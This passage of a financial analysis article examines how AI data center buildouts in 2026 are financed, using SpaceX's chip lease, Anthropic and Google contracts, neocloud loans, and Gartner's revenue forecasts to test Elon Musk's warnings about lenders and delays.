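SpaceX can also lose a customer if it delivers late. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total, but could cancel if SpaceX didn't provide the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). If a similar clause applied to the new chips, opening a site a few weeks late could put years of revenue at risk, although SpaceX could probably find another tenant while capacity is scarce.

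Starlink and launches bring in money that can help cover the rent. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.58 billion, of which $7.56 billion came from AI. The other $7.0 billion or so is more than twice the quarterly rent, though much of it must be spent on running satellites and rockets. If SpaceX leased chips for all 13 GW on these terms, the rent would reach about $24 billion a quarter, far more than the company's current revenue.

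SpaceX is also becoming more dependent on AI data centers. In May Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month by December, which with Google's fee comes to $12 billion a quarter. Anthropic will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX will owe rent on the new chips for almost five years.

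### Had lenders really stopped?

Musk gave both warnings just after SpaceX made progress on its own financing. He wrote about lenders the day after signing the commitment letter, and about the cash shortage the day after Apollo and Goldman announced the price. He also competes with neoclouds, and customers who fear their neocloud will fail have a good reason to rent from SpaceX instead. He may still be right. He had just been negotiating with lenders, so he probably knew their mood better than most people. SpaceX will also need to borrow again, so he has something to lose by frightening them.

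Several deals from the following weeks help test the claim. Most of the details below come from *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SOFR is a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing that lenders use to set floating rates.

| Borrower | Financing | Price or status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Convertible notes | 0.75%, plus the right to convert into shares |
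| SpaceX | $43.6 billion lease | 8.28% |
| CoreWeave | $4.3 billion loan with chips as collateral | SOFR plus 3 points |
| Core Scientific, a data center company | $925 million bridge loan | SOFR plus 3.5 points, rising to 4.75 |
| Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus | Turbine and equipment loans | 12.3% to 16.9% |
| ZanKore, in Indonesia | $3.1 billion loan | Missed its October target for bringing in other lenders |
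| Nscale, a neocloud | $1.0 billion from Nvidia | Due around November 16, still unconfirmed |

CoreWeave's loan is the clearest counterexample to Musk's claim. The company depends almost entirely on AI, yet about six weeks after Musk's post it was borrowing at 3 percentage points above the loan's benchmark rate. The safer $4.37 billion of SpaceX's bonds paid 2.9 points above US Treasuries. The two benchmarks differ, and fees can make a loan more expensive than its stated rate, but lenders were evidently still willing to lend to CoreWeave. Musk's claim fits the parent company's unsecured bonds much better, since yields on some of them had passed 16% by November.

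The terms were also strict for smaller borrowers. Core Scientific must repay its bridge loan within 364 days, and any money it raises from new shares, new debt or asset sales must go toward repayment first. It can borrow another $200 million only while the company is worth at least $3 billion. Core Scientific therefore can't rely on that extra money to cover a delay, because a late data center could push down its share price just when it needed to borrow.

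Fermi has only a non-binding letter of intent from a possible tenant, which helps explain its high interest rates. ZanKore is relying on Nvidia to rent capacity that ZanKore can't sell, but the two companies haven't finished the terms. ZanKore's missed target suggests that other lenders were reluctant to take a share of its loan. It doesn't prove that ZanKore has no money, because banks had underwritten the loan in September.

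Cape Fear Advisors concludes that rates depend on whose credit backs the equipment, which explains these deals better than Musk's rule about independent revenue. In March, CoreWeave borrowed at about 7% against a contract with Meta, a lower rate than SpaceX now pays despite its Starlink revenue. The CoreWeave loan came before the October scare, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the later deals follow the same pattern.

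Musk also predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. He expected few to survive but gave no date. Osmonbekov reports that in mid-October the research firm Gartner had predicted that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030. Gartner blamed high costs and business models that are too similar, so it expects many failures even if credit recovers.

A shortage of loans would put only some neoclouds out of business. A neocloud that has paid for its chips and has tenants can survive without borrowing, although it can't grow. One with half-finished sites or a large repayment due may fail within months. Seven financings, two of them for companies as strong as Amazon and SpaceX, aren't enough to show how many of the 200 neoclouds are at risk of failing that quickly. Most neoclouds are small, so their failures may attract little attention. The deals support a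 prediction that the industry will consolidate, but not that nearly all neoclouds will fail in 2027.

### Where the money will come from

The industry as a whole could probably raise enough money to cover the delays Musk warned about. Between late October and early December 2026, SpaceX's lease, Anthropic's share sales, Oracle's $20 billion and CoreWeave's new loan came to about $185 billion. By the earlier calculation, a three-month delay at every site would require at most about $125 billion in bridge funding from outside lenders.

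But companies raised that $185 billion for spending they had already planned, and nearly two-thirds went to Anthropic, which usually doesn't own the delayed data centers. Their owners will have to rely on cash from their other businesses, prepayments from customers such as Anthropic, credit from suppliers and debt secured by chips. Companies with none of these will have trouble, even in a year when investors supply record amounts.

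In its late November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk. It said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In SpaceX's lease, for example, bondholders depend on SpaceX's rent, SpaceX depends partly on Anthropic's fees, and Anthropic has just raised $26.0 billion from companies that include its suppliers. A fall in Anthropic's sales could therefore affect bond investors who have never lent to Anthropic.

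Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, told CNBC in October that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure because it competes with government borrowing. Apollo earns money by arranging scarce capital, so he has a stake in that claim. The SpaceX deal only partly supports it. The figures for SpaceX's safer bonds imply that Treasuries of similar length yielded almost 4.8%, which is consistent with heavy government borrowing. But an ordinary investment-grade company could still borrow at about 6%. The extra 2.3 points that SpaceX paid seem to reflect doubts about AI, chips and SpaceX itself more than a general lack of money.

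More companies will probably use deals like SpaceX's. Barclays thinks the bond market is struggling to absorb the largest cloud companies' unsecured debt, and expects more borrowing to move to shorter-term debt tied to chips and data centers. Scott Goodwin, cofounder of the hedge fund manager Diameter Capital Partners, estimates that companies need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips. Raising that much would take about 34 deals the size of SpaceX's.

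This would make delays harder to finance. With an ordinary $43.6 billion bond at the same rate, SpaceX would owe about $0.9 billion of interest a quarter and repay the principal years later. The lease costs it $3.2 billion a quarter from the start because the payments include principal. Faster repayment is safer for lenders, but a company waiting for electricity needs more than three times as much cash each quarter to make the payments.

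### Late revenue or too little revenue?

A loan can help a data center's owner get through a delay if customers are waiting, but it only makes the eventual loss larger if they will never pay enough to cover the data center's cost. Musk described a problem of delay, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that generative AI doesn't earn enough to justify what companies spend on it.

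Gartner's October forecast is closer to Marcus's view. Gartner estimated that data center owners need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover capital spending and financing costs, but expected only $3.6 trillion of AI revenue from businesses and consumers, a gap of $5 trillion. By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay across the industry would mean about $80 billion in missed receipts, which is far too little to explain that gap. If Gartner is even roughly right, the revenue shortfall is a bigger problem than the delays Musk is worried about.

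CoreWeave and Oracle together have almost $800 billion of contracted future revenue, but this is weaker evidence against Gartner than it seems. Much of it is money that AI companies have promised to pay, including $300 billion from OpenAI to Oracle. The AI companies must first earn that money from their own customers or keep raising it from investors. The contracts make CoreWeave's and Oracle's revenue safer, but they don't show that the AI companies' customers will pay for the computing power.

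Anthropic's third-quarter results give a rough idea of how much those customers would have to spend. The company had $1.72 in sales per dollar of computing costs, which left it fairly close to breaking even. At that ratio, a site that rents for $12 billion a year needs about $21 billion of annual AI sales. The 33 GW that the industry might add in 2027 would need about $680 billion, or ten times Anthropic's current annual pace of sales. This estimate is too high to the extent that companies use the capacity for advertising or other businesses, as Meta does. Gartner's forecast may also leave out some of the money from those businesses.

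Ten times Anthropic's sales is a lot, but it is less far-fetched than it sounds because Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If it grew that fast each quarter for another year, Anthropic alone would be selling at a pace of about $314 billion a year, compared with only about $100 billion if it grew 10% a quarter. Gartner and the optimists therefore disagree largely about how long this growth will last, and a few more quarters of results will make that much clearer.

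Rental prices suggest that both sides could be right at different times. A six-year GB300 contract costs $4.00 an hour, while a one-year contract costs $6.75. If the first year of the longer contract is also priced at $6.75, the other five average $3.45, about half as much. Part of the difference is an ordinary discount for a long commitment, but customers and owners also seem to expect capacity to become less scarce. If they are right, a delay could do lasting damage, because the owner misses months of high rent and can make them up, if at all, only when rents are lower.

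Lenders have prepared for this. SpaceX's rent repays each batch of chips in 4.75 years, while CoreWeave assumes in its accounts that its equipment lasts six. After two years of payments, SpaceX would owe about 49% of the equipment's original price, so lenders who seized it then could sell it for half that price and still roughly break even. In *AI Compute Financings* (2026), the rating agency KBRA examines the same risk by asking whether customers will still want the chips at an attractive price after the first contract ends, which matters more than whether the chips still work.

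The following evidence would help separate a delay from a lasting shortage of revenue:

| Evidence | If revenue is only late | If revenue is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Newly powered capacity | Customers fill it quickly | Working chips stay idle |
| Short-term rents | Stay high until late sites open | Fall even while many sites are late |
| Customers of late sites | Wait, prepay or pay more elsewhere | Cancel and don't replace the capacity |
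| AI companies' sales | Rise when they get more computing power | Stay flat after they get it |
| Bridge loans | Owners repay them soon after opening | Owners need extensions after opening |
| Renewed contracts | Prices cover the remaining debt | Prices fall below what owners need |

In late 2026 the evidence in the first few rows mostly supported Musk's explanation. Amazon's customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as it opened, CoreWeave had raised its prices, and many of its customers were paying in advance. But these are signs of demand during a shortage, when even a business with poor long-term prospects may pay high prices for chips. A fall in rents wouldn't be conclusive on its own either, since it could mean that the late sites had opened.

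Contract renewals will be the most useful test, but they will also take the longest to arrive. Many of the contracts behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan should come up for renewal around 2029.
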